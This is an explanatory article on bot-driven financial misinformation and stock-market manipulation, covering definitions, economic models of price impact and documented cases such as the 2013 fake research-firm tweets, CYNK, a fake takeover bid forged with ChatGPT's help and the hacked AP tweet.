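# Bot-driven financial misinformation and stock-market manipulation

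## Bots, false claims and share prices

Bot-driven financial misinformation is the spread of false or misleading claims about companies, shares or whole markets by automated social media accounts, or bots. Some of the people behind these accounts hope to profit by moving a share price. The subject therefore falls under market manipulation, which means deceiving other investors about a security (a share, bond or other tradable claim), or distorting its price, in ways that securities law forbids. Assessing a suspected case requires finding out whether the account was automated, whether the claim was false, and whether the claim moved the price.

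Whether a post came from a bot, whether it was false and whether it moved a share price are separate questions. People post lies by hand, bots repost accurate headlines, and a share can fall after a false post because of an unrelated profit warning. Most of the evidence answers only one or two of these questions. *$FAKE* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) found that bots made up most of the accounts behind the largest bursts of stock talk on Twitter (now X), but did not test whether prices responded. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) started from an undercover investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It found that fraudulent articles raised both prices and trading by small investors, but it did not study automation. *Social media bots and stock markets* (Fan, Talavera and Tran, 2019) linked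 bot posts about 55 large British companies to share returns and trading, and states in a footnote that it does not cover fake information in general. *X Bots and Earnings Announcements* (Hanousek, Hanousek and Sokolov, 2025) gets closer to cause and effect by using breakdowns in CAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites set to keep software out. This design helps show whether bots move prices, but not whether their posts were true.

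### What counts as a bot

A bot is a social media account that uses software to produce all or most of its posts. The California Business and Professions Code (2024) similarly defines a bot as an automated account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. Neither definition requires the posts to be false or harmful, so a useful account that automatically posts the closing price of gold every evening is also a bot.

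The word "bot" has had other meanings, which still cause confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) trace its history in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. In the 1990s it referred to web crawlers, which download and index pages. In the 2000s security researchers used it for computers that malware had taken over, and it later came to mean a type of Twitter account. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the often-repeated estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic mostly counts crawlers and similar programs, which do not interact with people on social platforms.

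In finance, social media bots are most likely to be confused with trading programs, software that places buy and sell orders. People often call these programs "trading bots", but they have no followers and post nothing. Some of them do, however, trade based on news and social media posts. Cresci and colleagues warn that large quantities of fictitious posts could cause such systems severe problems. In principle, then, a false post could affect a price without any human having read it.

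A person who runs several fake accounts by hand is not operating bots. Such an account is usually called a sockpuppet, and Gorwa and Guilbeault want to reserve that word for accounts under manual control. They complain that press coverage of "Russian bots" after the 2016 US election did not distinguish automated accounts from those run by paid staff. Bots tend to leave traces that a single sockpuppet need not. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) lists sudden appearance in large numbers and simultaneous posting of identical text. But hired workers copying from a script can produce much the same pattern. If forty accounts praise one mining company in the same words within a minute, that is good evidence that they are coordinated, meaning that they act together while appearing independent, but weaker evidence that they are automated.

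Hacked and impersonating accounts can do damage without automation, through a single message typed by a person. A hacked account belongs to a real person or organisation, so an intruder who posts from it reaches the owner's followers and benefits from the owner's reputation. An impersonator opens a new account under a copied name and logo. Some technical definitions still count hijacked accounts as bots, as *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes, so "bot attack" in a headline may refer to an incident with no automated posting.

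Researchers call accounts that mix automated and human posting cyborgs. It can be unclear whether such an account is a bot, as when software posts a newspaper's every headline and an editor occasionally steps in, or when an investor schedules a week of posts on Sunday night. Gorwa and Guilbeault found no agreed threshold, so the "mostly" in the definition is a judgement, and each study has to set its own threshold. Fan and colleagues, for instance, classed an account as a bot if its posting looked suspicious on more than half of the days it was active.

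AI-written text does not prove that an account is a bot. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025) examines investors who use generative AI in what they publish on Seeking Alpha, a stock analysis site, and on Reddit's r/WallStreetBets forum. Someone who chooses to publish an article drafted by a language model is still a person running an account. Many bots also use no AI and repost other people's messages according to a fixed script.

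### False claims, promotion and amplification

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the person posting it knows that it is false. Misleading claims include statements that are accurate word for word but give a false impression, usually because of what they leave out. The poster's knowledge can matter a great deal in court, but it matters much less to the share price, since a reader who sells because of a false report of a factory fire would do so even if the author believed the report.

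Many posts about shares make no checkable claim. "This one doubles by Christmas", for example, is a prediction. Research on false claims needs statements that somebody can look up, such as "the company has lost its export licence". This is one reason there is much less research on false claims than on bullish or bearish tone.

Promotion means urging people to buy, and it can be sincere. It can also break the law without any false statement about the company. The SEC's *Social Media and Stock Tip Scams* describes touting, which is promoting a stock without properly disclosing payment for it, and scalping, which is recommending a stock to drive up its price and then selling into the rise. In both, promoters hide their own interest. Another SEC alert gives the example of an investment newsletter that looks independent but whose publisher takes money to feature a stock. Courts still hear such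 cases. According to Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial*, a New York federal judge refused a new trial to a trader liable for a $2.5 million scalping scheme. That kind of judgment establishes unlawful promotion, but it does not by itself show that anyone lied about the company's business or used a bot to do so.

Amplification means repeating or reposting a message so that it reaches more people or looks more popular than it is. The message may be true, or may only express anger. PYMNTS's *Gen AI Tools Lower Cost and Increase Frequency of Bot Attacks* describes networks of bots that write their own posts about brands and also like, share and reply to existing ones. If a real customer complains about a real delay and a thousand bots share the complaint, they create a false impression that a thousand people care, even though the complaint itself is true.

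Some amplified posts contain almost no message. Cresci and colleagues studied posts with cashtags, which are ticker symbols written with a dollar sign, such as $AAPL for Apple. During sudden bursts of activity, the average post carried six cashtags, compared with two in the whole dataset, and suspicious posts listed a few famous companies alongside many tiny, unrelated ones. About 60 percent of the posts in these bursts were reposts, compared with 22 percent overall. The researchers interpreted this as an attempt to promote low-value stocks by attaching them to popular names. They may well be right, but a bare list of ticker symbols contains no claim to fact-check.

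*Machine Tweeting* (Chen, 2026) provides a clearer example, using companies' own posts announcing their earnings. The posts were accurate, though many companies stressed the good news and played down the bad. Where bots spread such posts more widely, the share price rose slightly more over the following days and then lost part of that gain. So bots may be able to affect a share price without anyone making a false statement, and a search limited to provable lies would miss this.

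### Share prices and two ways to profit

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company, and its price is what a buyer and seller last agreed on. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives the company's market value, or market capitalisation, so a company with 50 million shares at $4 each is worth $200 million. In the data that Cresci and colleagues collected, the median company on the New York Stock Exchange was worth $1.81 billion, while the median company on the over-the-counter market, where listing requirements are far looser, was worth about $31 million. An index combines many share prices into one number. The FTSE 100 follows a hundred of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

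Trading volume is the number of shares that change hands in a period, and volatility is how widely the price swings. Fan and colleagues use a measure of volatility that needs only the day's highest and lowest prices:

volatility = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ (2 × √(ln 2))

A share that traded between 98 and 102 pence has a volatility of about 2.4 percent for that day, even if it closed where it opened. Volume and volatility can therefore both jump even when the price ends the day unchanged. A finding that "the market reacted" to bots may refer to volume, volatility or price, so it is worth checking which one the study measured.

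The best-known way to profit from a false claim is the pump-and-dump. Suppose a promoter buys 100,000 shares at 50 cents, spends a week spreading a false story about a takeover, and sells at an average of 80 cents to people who believed it. The promoter makes $30,000 before costs. The buyers are left with shares whose price depended entirely on the story.

Manipulators can also profit by pushing a price down, usually through short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender, making money if the price has dropped. The manipulator must sell before spreading the false news. For example, someone who sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $20, spreads a false report of a criminal investigation, and buys them back at $18 makes $20,000, less the cost of borrowing. The SEC's alert describes a variant that needs no borrowing, in which fraudsters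 start a negative rumour, wait for the price to plummet, and buy shares at the artificially low price.

In both schemes, the price only has to stay wrong until the manipulator has traded, and an hour may be enough. The manipulator doesn't have to fool everyone, particularly in a thinly traded stock, where so few shares trade each day that modest orders move the price. However, the SEC warns that pump-and-dump schemes also affect companies on the major exchanges.

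ThinkAdvisor's *4 Ways to Spot Social Media Investing Scams* (2014) reported an SEC warning that fraudsters could use social media to reach large numbers of people with little effort or money, while staying anonymous or posing as credible sources. FINRA (2025), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, cites a survey in which 24 percent of investors said they got information from social media. Among respondents under 30, 35 percent said they relied on it, compared with 13 percent of those aged 65 and over.

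### Abnormal returns and event studies

A share that drops on a day when the whole market drops needs no false post to explain it. Researchers therefore work with the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the market's movement does not account for. The return, R, is the percentage change in the share's price over the period, here one day, plus any dividend:

AR = R − (α + β × market return)

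The term in brackets is the expected return. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and alpha (α) is its average return on a day when the market does not move. For example, if a share has α = 0 and β = 1.2 and the market rises 0.5 percent, the share's expected return is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6 percent. If the share falls 1.4 percent that day, its abnormal return is −1.4 − 0.6 = −2.0 percent.

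Researchers estimate alpha and beta from the share's own history. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the standard introduction to the method, suggests using, for example, the 120 trading days before the event. The event is left out because the price movement being studied would distort the estimates. Fan and colleagues use a 100-day period that ends well before the event.

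In one of their cases, the daily count of positive bot posts mentioning Pearson, the British publisher, rose from 18 to 4,349 at the start of May 2017. Pearson's shares rose 1.01 percent and the FTSE 100 rose 0.63 percent. With α = 0 and β = 1, the roughest version of the formula, the abnormal return is 0.38 percent. Shares in large companies often move that much on ordinary days, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the bots affected the price.

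An event study reduces the influence of unrelated news by averaging across many similar events, such as every day on which bot posts about a company surged. It treats the date of each event as day zero, then averages the abnormal returns for that day and the days around it. Unrelated news pushes some of the shares up and others down, so much of its effect cancels out, making an effect common to all the events easier to detect. The averages for later days also show any reversal of the initial price move, which researchers often read as a sign that the move had no basis.

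An average abnormal return describes how prices moved relative to a statistical benchmark, and treating it as the effect of an event takes further assumptions, as the online text *Event Studies* explains. With bots, the assumption most likely to fail is that the posts came before the price moves. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* (2026) reports that bots respond more strongly to US stocks after negative returns and on days of heavy selling. If bots post more about shares that are already falling, an event study can find a reliable link between bot posts and losses even when the posts had no effect, and adding more events will not remove that link.

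## Why a false post could move a price, and in which stocks

A false post contains no real information about what a company is worth, so it should not affect the share price in an informationally efficient market, where prices already reflect what investors can know. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, an earlier paper on the fraudulent articles that the SEC investigated, point out that this makes false claims an unusually clean test of market efficiency. To judge whether a price moved too much or too little after genuine news, researchers need a theory of how far it should have moved, whereas under any theory of prices a false claim should not move it at all.

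The economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama gave the classic argument for expecting a false post to have no effect on a share's price. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) sets out their argument before disputing it. If gullible investors push a $10 share up to $11, better-informed traders, called arbitrageurs, sell to them until the price is back near $10. The gullible investors have bought high and will sell low, so they lose money and eventually leave the market.

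A false post can move a price only if investors, or programs trading for them, see it and enough of them believe it or trade as if they did. Their orders have to be large compared with normal trading in the stock, and traders who know the post is false must be too slow or too nervous to trade against them. Most false posts probably fail because hardly anyone reads them.

### Getting noticed

Small investors can choose from thousands of stocks and cannot study them all. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, found that individuals are net buyers of stocks that catch their attention: those in the news, those with unusually heavy trading, and those with a sharp one-day price move. Attention matters less when they sell, because they mostly choose among the few stocks they already own.

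A post can lead people to buy a stock without convincing them that the post is true. Someone who sees an unknown mining company's ticker forty times in a morning may look it up and buy a few shares while doubting the story. Heavy trading and sharp price moves also attract attention, so a first round of buying could bring in people who never saw the post.

It also suggests that false good news can move a price more easily than false bad news. Any reader can buy the share, but only its current owners and short sellers can sell it, and few small investors sell short.

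### Repetition mistaken for agreement

When five people mention the same takeover rumour, it can feel like five separate reports, even if they all read the same post. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models this failure to allow for repetition. In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are, as well as how accurate they are.

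Pedersen (2022), in *Game On*, applies this kind of learning to a stock market. Some investors are naive and keep averaging their own opinion with the opinions of the people they follow. Others are "fanatics", who never change their minds and may be spreading false news. Suppose a naive investor thinks a share is worth $10, and each day gives 20 percent weight to a fanatic who insists on $20. Her estimate rises to $12 after one day (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20), then to $13.60, then to $14.88, and keeps moving towards $20, even though she has learned nothing new since the first day. If she also gives 20 percent weight to a rational investor who sticks to $10, her estimate ends up at $15.

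A fanatic's influence on the market as a whole depends on the audience. Pedersen calculates it by multiplying each follower's attention to the fanatic by that follower's own influence, then adding up the results. Ten thousand bot followers that no investor reads would add nothing to this sum, while a single celebrity who passes the message on could add a great deal.

Some evidence from real investors fits Pedersen's predictions. *The Rise of Reddit*, which tested them, found that positive posts on Reddit predicted higher returns, especially when the posters had more influence. *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* found that financial influencers affected small investors' trades more if they had many followers or a central place in the network. But *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), a laboratory study, found that influence depended on listening to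 many people as well as being heard by many. If that is also true in markets, an account that only broadcasts may have less influence than its follower count suggests.

Readers who know about bots can also discount what they see, so a fake consensus works best on people who underestimate how much of it is fake. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) models people who decide one after another whether to buy something of unknown quality. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not and can see what earlier people did, but some of the apparent buyers are fake and always buy. If the hint is right 70 percent of the time and no buyers are fake, seeing the first person buy multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. If that person has an even chance of being fake, a purchase is 85 percent likely for a good item and 65 percent likely for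 a bad one, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

### When spreading a rumour pays

A rumour can be profitable even if it is honest. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has real information but too little money to exploit it fully. She buys, then spreads a vague tip. Her followers cannot tell how good the news is, so they sometimes push the price too high, and she can then profit a second time by trading against them. In the model, followers also gain on average, at the expense of investors trading for other reasons, which helps explain why anyone listens to tips.

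*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that an insider or stock-market guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Even honest inside information is often wrong, so the public cannot be sure whether a bad tip was a lie or a mistake. Each failed tip still loses the manipulator some credibility, and this loss is the main limit on the profit.

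Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, corrects van Bommel's claim that an informed rumourmonger can always profit, and shows how sharply noise can reduce the effect. A rumour moves the price by the average gap between the share's true value and its starting price, multiplied by a credibility factor. In the simplest version:

credibility = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × n)

q is the chance that an informed person is spreading rumours, and n is the chance that someone is spreading random ones when no informed person is present. With an average gap of $1, if q and n are both 50 percent, credibility is 0.67 and a rumour moves the price by 67 cents. If q is 5 percent and n is 100 percent, credibility is 0.05 and the price moves by 5 cents. The informed rumourmonger can profit only if trading a share costs less than two-thirds of the price movement, so in the second case costs of 4 cents a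 share would rule out a profit.

Contradictory rumours work even less well, because followers in the model do nothing when they see both good and bad ones. Gelsomini also finds that the rumourmonger makes no profit when a share's possible values are close together. The same is true when they fall into two groups, far above and far below the current price, because the price then can't overshoot by enough. He suggests this may happen with some penny stocks, so not every tiny stock may be an easy target. However, this finding applies to an informed person waiting for the price to overshoot, and someone who simply invents a story has a different calculation to make.

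Schmidt's *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors* describes a model in which an investor who spreads a rumour and has to sell soon does better by telling the truth, because later news will support the rumour and the price. An investor who can wait does better by lying and then trading on the reversal. Schmidt found that newspaper takeover rumours came true more often, and moved prices more, when a company's institutional owners tended to trade with short horizons. So investors seem to judge the credibility of a rumour even when they don't know who started it. A pump-and-dump promoter who sells before any news arrives to test the story has little of this incentive to tell the truth.

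### What automation changes

Once someone has written a false claim and set up bot accounts, posting another thousand copies costs almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if nearly all of its posts fail. Extra copies also make the claim more likely to be noticed and make more people appear to agree with it. On a platform that ranks topics by recent activity, a burst of posts may put a ticker on the trending list, where people who follow none of the bots can see it.

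A new bot has no reputation or followers, and software can't provide them. Placing bots well in a network can partly make up for this. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* models a network in which bots promote a falsehood that gradually spreads, making people less likely to learn the truth. The 2019 paper also finds that choosing the bots' positions carefully disrupts learning more than placing them by intuitive rules of thumb. A few bots that reach well-connected people might therefore achieve more than thousands that post to each other. Posting too much can also backfire, since by Gelsomini's formula a flood of worthless rumours makes investors ignore the next one. Someone who hacks a trusted account gains its reputation and followers and doesn't need to post in volume.

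Trading programs that act on news or posts also shorten the reaction time. Such a program takes in a stream of text, identifies the company, classifies the news as good or bad, and sends an order before a person could finish reading the sentence. Schmidt cites a 2010 report that hedge funds and data companies were already searching Twitter for news and sentiment. Fan and colleagues cite Gross-Klussmann and Hautsch (2011), who found that returns, volatility and trading volume in British stocks reacted to news items from a Reuters system that scores each item's sentiment.

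That study covered professional news, and a well-designed trading program would give little weight to an unknown account. But if the program treats the source as reliable, the price may move before anyone has checked the claim. Programs can react just as quickly to a denial, so the episode could be over within minutes, and a study that uses only closing prices would miss it.

### From orders to price

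How far a given amount of buying moves a price depends on how much of the stock normally trades. Researchers have found that the average effect of a large order follows a square-root rule:

ΔP/P ≈ σ × √(Q/V)

ΔP/P is the proportional price change, σ (sigma) is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the value of the extra buying, and V is the value of all trading in the stock on a normal day. The full rule includes a constant, set to 1 here for simplicity. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tested the rule on all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years and found an average exponent of 0.489, very close to the 0.5 of a square root, and an average constant of 0.84. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated a constant between 0.63 and 0.77 for Apple shares.

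Suppose a false post leads people to buy $250,000 of a small stock with daily volatility of 5 percent and daily turnover of $1 million. The extra buying is a quarter of normal turnover, so the price rises by about 5 percent times the square root of a quarter, or 2.5 percent. The same $250,000 spent on a large stock with volatility of 1.5 percent and turnover of $5 billion would raise its price by about 0.01 percent, or one cent on a $100 share. Because of the square root, doubling either effect would take four times as much buying.

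These numbers are rough, because both examples lie outside the range where the rule works well. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million orders from US institutional investors and found that the rule fit well when an order made up between about 0.1 and 10 percent of the day's trading. The small-stock order is 25 percent of the day's trading, a size at which the measured effect levels off or even falls, though the researchers suspect this is partly because investors buy more when prices drop. The large-stock order is only 0.005 percent, so small that other investors' orders in the same direction make its effect hard to measure. For a $100,000 purchase of the small stock, which is at the upper end of the reliable range, the rule gives a rise of 1.6 percent.

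The data also left out highly illiquid stocks, which pump-and-dump promoters might find most attractive. The rule describes orders that investors spread out over time. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* notes that the rule holds when execution is neither too fast nor too slow, so a rush of buyers within two minutes could move the price by a different amount.

*Co-impact* found that prices responded to total buying minus selling, regardless of how many investors it came from. This supports applying the rule to a crowd, so 500 people spending $500 each should have about the same effect as one fund spending $250,000. But the rule only describes an average, and even the best-fitting version of the formula explained about 0.35 percent of the variation in daily price moves. A 2.5 percent rise is also well within an ordinary day's movement for a stock with 5 percent daily volatility, so a successful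 manipulation could be hard to see in the price of a single stock.

### Why informed traders may hold back

Arbitrageurs who know that a story is false still take a risk when they bet against it. Suppose the story pushes a $10 share to $13. A short seller who sells at $13 makes $3 if the price falls back to $10, but she loses $5 if excitement first carries it to $18 and she has to close her position there. De Long and colleagues use the term "noise traders" for investors who trade on worthless information, and "noise-trader risk" for the danger that these investors' mistakes will get worse before they get better.

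Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r. One always costs 1. The other is in limited supply, like shares, and would also cost 1 if everyone were rational. With noise traders in the market, its price is:

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²s²/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the proportion of investors who are noise traders, ρ is how much they currently overestimate the next price, ρ\* is how much they overestimate it on average, s² is the variance of their error, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. A false story that temporarily raises ρ increases the price through the second term. If a fifth of investors are noise traders, r is 5 percent, and the story raises their estimate by 0.10 above its usual level, the price rises by 0.2 × 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.019, which is roughly 2 percent of the rational price. The last term is the discount that investors demand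 for the risk that noise traders' mood will change, a risk that exists even though the dividend is certain.

GameStop, an American video game retailer, shows how large the risk of short selling can be. *The Rise of Reddit* reports that its closing share price rose from $17.25 on 4 January 2021 to $325 on 29 January, during a wave of enthusiasm on social media. The paper also found that positive posts from influential users discouraged short selling more generally. This can happen without false claims or bots, but a manipulator could also benefit from traders' reluctance to short a stock.

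The model fits false posts imperfectly. De Long and colleagues state that the noise has to affect the whole market. If investors make unrelated mistakes about many small stocks, arbitrageurs can spread their bets across those stocks and remove the errors. The model also depends on arbitrageurs having short horizons compared with how long noise traders' moods last. Arbitrageurs therefore have much more to fear from a story that a forum repeats for weeks than from a rumour that the company will deny within the hour.

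So the argument that false posts move small stocks more easily has to rest on more ordinary obstacles to correcting their prices. Finding out the truth about an obscure company takes work, and the possible profit from correcting a $31 million company's share price may not justify the effort. Borrowing its shares to sell short may be expensive or impossible. Many analysts and professional investors watch large companies, so somebody will usually notice a false claim quickly.

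### Predictions for the evidence

If this account is right, false posts should mostly move small, thinly traded stocks, especially those that small investors own. Kogan and colleagues found that fraudulent articles had their effects in stocks like these. Claims from accounts with real followings should also move prices more than the same claims from new bots.

The price should later reverse, because buying based on a false claim adds no lasting information. But prices also partly reverse after ordinary orders. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) studied more than 8 million institutional orders in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* and found that about two-thirds of the peak price effect remained at the end of the day, and perhaps one-third after several weeks. They also cite earlier evidence that the effect of uninformed trades eventually disappears. A partial reversal is therefore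 weak evidence that a claim was false, while a complete reversal is stronger evidence.

Trading volume should respond more than price. A disputed claim makes some people buy and others sell. All of those trades add to volume, but only the difference between buying and selling moves the price. If posts about the small stock above led to $250,000 of buy orders and $240,000 of sell orders, they would add up to $490,000 of trading, almost half a normal day's turnover. The net buying of $10,000 would move the price by only 0.5 percent under the square-root rule.

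The main exception is a false claim about the whole market that comes from a source investors trust and is relayed by other accounts. False reports of this kind briefly moved US share indices in 2013 and 2025. When professional traders and headline-reading programs all act on the same announcement at once, they change the prices at which they will trade, so an index can jump before much buying or selling takes place. Small investors' orders could not do this, as the large-stock example shows. The jump should also reverse quickly, because so many people have a reason to check the claim.

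## Documented cases of false claims followed by price moves

In most of the best-documented cases, a false claim appeared to come from a source that investors already trusted. Court filings and news timelines record some of these cases almost to the minute. The record also includes two attempts that had no known effect on prices, and one enormous price rise that people often blame on bots, though the regulator's findings offer little support for this.

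### Fake research firms on Twitter, 2013

In January 2013 James Craig, a trader in Scotland, created a Twitter account that imitated Muddy Waters, a research firm known for accusing companies of fraud. According to the SEC (2015) complaint against him, he copied the firm's logo and used a name close to that of its founder, Carson Block. On 29 January he falsely announced that the US Department of Justice was investigating Audience, which made noise-suppression technology. He sent eight tweets in 85 minutes, six of them reposts of the first. The SEC did not allege automation, and a person could easily send that many tweets by hand in that time.

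The first tweet went out at 11:44 am New York time and the last at 1:09 pm, but the market hardly reacted until about 2:19 pm, when Audience's shares began to fall sharply. They dropped 28 percent, from $12.35 to $8.87, and the fall triggered an automatic trading halt on Nasdaq at 2:22 pm. The real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax at 2:30 pm. By 2:38 pm the shares were trading at an average of $12.28, within 1 percent of their price before the fall. More than 840,000 shares changed hands that day, compared with about 77,900 the day before.

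Someone with a larger audience may have repeated the claim shortly before 2:19 pm, which would explain the long delay, but the SEC did not identify such a person. Even so, the price's rapid return to almost exactly its old level is strong evidence that the hoax caused the fall, because a denial from Muddy Waters would not have reversed a fall caused by real bad news.

The next day Craig posed as Citron Research, another research firm, and tweeted that the US Food and Drug Administration had seized drug trial papers from Sarepta Therapeutics. He posted at 11:15 am, and this time the market reacted quickly, with trading volume beginning to climb at about 11:18 am. The price fell 16 percent, from $29.30 to $24.50, but by 11:23 am it had regained about four-fifths of the loss, averaging $28.32. Sarepta did not issue a statement until about 5:30 pm, so traders had already either spotted the fake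 or decided that the fall was excessive.

Craig planned to buy while the price was low and sell after it recovered, but he bought too late, about ten minutes after each fall began. He made about $9 on $3,549 of Audience shares and about $88 on $19,537 of Sarepta shares. *Scottish Citizen Indicted For Twitter-Based Stock Manipulation Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, lists his first-day purchases as 300 Audience shares and 700 Sarepta shares. If he had bought them at the day's lows and sold at the recovered prices, he would have made roughly $1,000 on Audience and $2,700 on Sarepta. The SEC estimated that investors who sold during the two dips lost about $1.5 million in total.

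Craig settled the SEC's case in 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019) reports a payment of $217, including interest. Prosecutors had also indicted him for securities fraud in 2015, and in May 2017 the US asked Britain to extradite him. His appeal reached the UK Supreme Court in *Craig v Her Majesty’s Advocate* (2022), nine years after the tweets. The detailed times and prices in the SEC's civil complaint are easy to check against trading records, but no court tested the complaint at trial.

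### CYNK Technology, 2014

CYNK Technology had a business address in Belize City and no assets or operations. According to the finance magazine CFO, its share price rose from less than 10 cents to a high of $21.95 on 10 July 2014, which valued the company at more than $6 billion.

Writers on social media bots often present CYNK as a case of bots moving a share price. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2016), Ferrara and colleagues wrote that a bot campaign had made CYNK look widely discussed, and that trading algorithms had detected the conversation and bought heavily. If that were right, CYNK would be the most dramatic known example.

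The false claim that the SEC alleged was in a registration statement, a document that companies file with the regulator about the shares they offer. The SEC (2015) accused Philip Kueber, a Canadian, of hiding his control of the company and its supposedly unrestricted shares behind sham chief executives and straw shareholders, people who held shares in name only. According to CFO, they were mostly his relatives and associates. The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2014), which stopped trading on 11 July, cited doubts about the available information and "potentially manipulative transactions", meaning trades rather than posts. The SEC's *Philip Thomas Kueber* (2018), a summary of the case and its outcome, mentions neither bots nor social media.

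Hidden ownership could also explain the price more simply. At $21.95 a share, a value of $6 billion implies more than 270 million shares. If one person controls nearly all of them and doesn't sell, buyers have to compete for the few that remain, and a small number of trades can set the price. Market value is that price multiplied by all the shares, including those nobody was trading, so it could reach $6 billion without anyone investing close to that amount.

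Trading stayed suspended for ten days, and when it resumed, the company had no business to support the share price. Campos (2014), in *Cynk shares fall below $1*, reported that the shares dropped to 60 cents. Kueber made no profit from the rise because the suspension came before he could sell. He consented to a final judgment in October 2018 and also faced criminal charges over related conduct. The regulator's record supports a case of concealed ownership but does not establish that posts of any kind caused the rise, although bots may have posted about CYNK that summer and some buyers may have noticed the stock because of them.

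### A fake takeover bid prepared with ChatGPT

Christopher Woolcott, a shareholder from south-east London, invented a £154 million cash bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas producer in Trinidad listed in London and Toronto. Between May and November 2024 he bought almost £70,000 of its shares in his own name and those of his wife and son. He then contacted the company as "Simon Jones" of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm that didn't exist. To show the buyer could pay, he forged a letter from HSBC describing £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility.

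Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that Woolcott told investigators he had prepared the papers with templates and guidance from ChatGPT, logos downloaded from Google and improvised signatures. He later met Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, at a London hotel, where he used the name Greg Thomas and a fake Boston accent and urged the board to announce the bid. He had also joined a Discord chat group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the news. ChatGPT helped him write the forgeries, but he did everything else himself, and there is no sign that he used bots.

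Woolcott's fake takeover bid produced no price move to report because Baay found the offer too good to be true and the scheme failed before investors could react. In *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's market regulator, said Woolcott stood to benefit from any price rise "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market". The bid was worth about twice the company's market value, so a successful announcement might have doubled the value of his shares and earned him about £70,000.

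On 10 September 2026 Woolcott pleaded guilty to four offences, one of fraud by false representation and the other three for forging documents. The FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026) reports that on 10 November he received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years. His guilty pleas establish the deception more firmly than Craig's settlement does, but the case provides no evidence about how prices respond to false claims.

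### An AI-written rumour article in China

On 20 May 2026 an internet user in Sichuan, surnamed Wang, published an article with false claims about Chinese shares. He had used an AI model to generate the article, which was about 3,000 characters long. It contained invented information about stamp duty, a tax on share trades, and about "T+0" trading, which would let investors sell shares on the day they buy them. It also contained speculation about rules for computer-driven trading and misleading market forecasts.

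Police found that Wang wanted income from online traffic, according to *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The article was taken down, and local police gave him an administrative penalty, which is less serious than a criminal conviction. Xinhua reported no price movement and no trading by Wang. He could earn money from readers whether or not they traded, so financial misinformation of this kind can continue even if it never moves a price. The software wrote the text, but Wang chose to upload it, so nothing in the case shows that he ran a bot.

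### The hacked Associated Press account, April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, falsely tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The account had almost two million followers, and the hackers used a single tweet and no bot network. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility.

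The tweet appeared at about 1:07 pm New York time. Within about three minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 140 points, or about 1 percent. The companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, lost about $136 billion in value on paper. AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and by about 1:13 pm prices had recovered.

Many observers blamed trading programs that read the news. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but a human trader can also sell or cancel an order to buy within three minutes of seeing an AP headline. Either way, the evidence that the tweet caused the fall is unusually strong, because prices dropped just after it appeared and recovered once people learned that it was false.

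No one is known to have made a trading profit from the hack. In 2016 US prosecutors charged alleged members of the group over this and other hacks, but not with market manipulation.

### The fake Pentagon explosion, May 2023

On 22 May 2023, social media users shared a picture of black smoke beside a large building and claimed it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was probably AI-generated, since parts of the fence and the building blurred into each other. It was online before 9 am New York time but spread much further at around 10 am, when larger accounts shared it. One of them, called Bloomberg Feed, had a paid verification badge but no connection with the news company Bloomberg. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, also shared the claim. Some of the accounts that reposted the picture may have been bots, but there is no public proof that bots were the reason it spread so widely.

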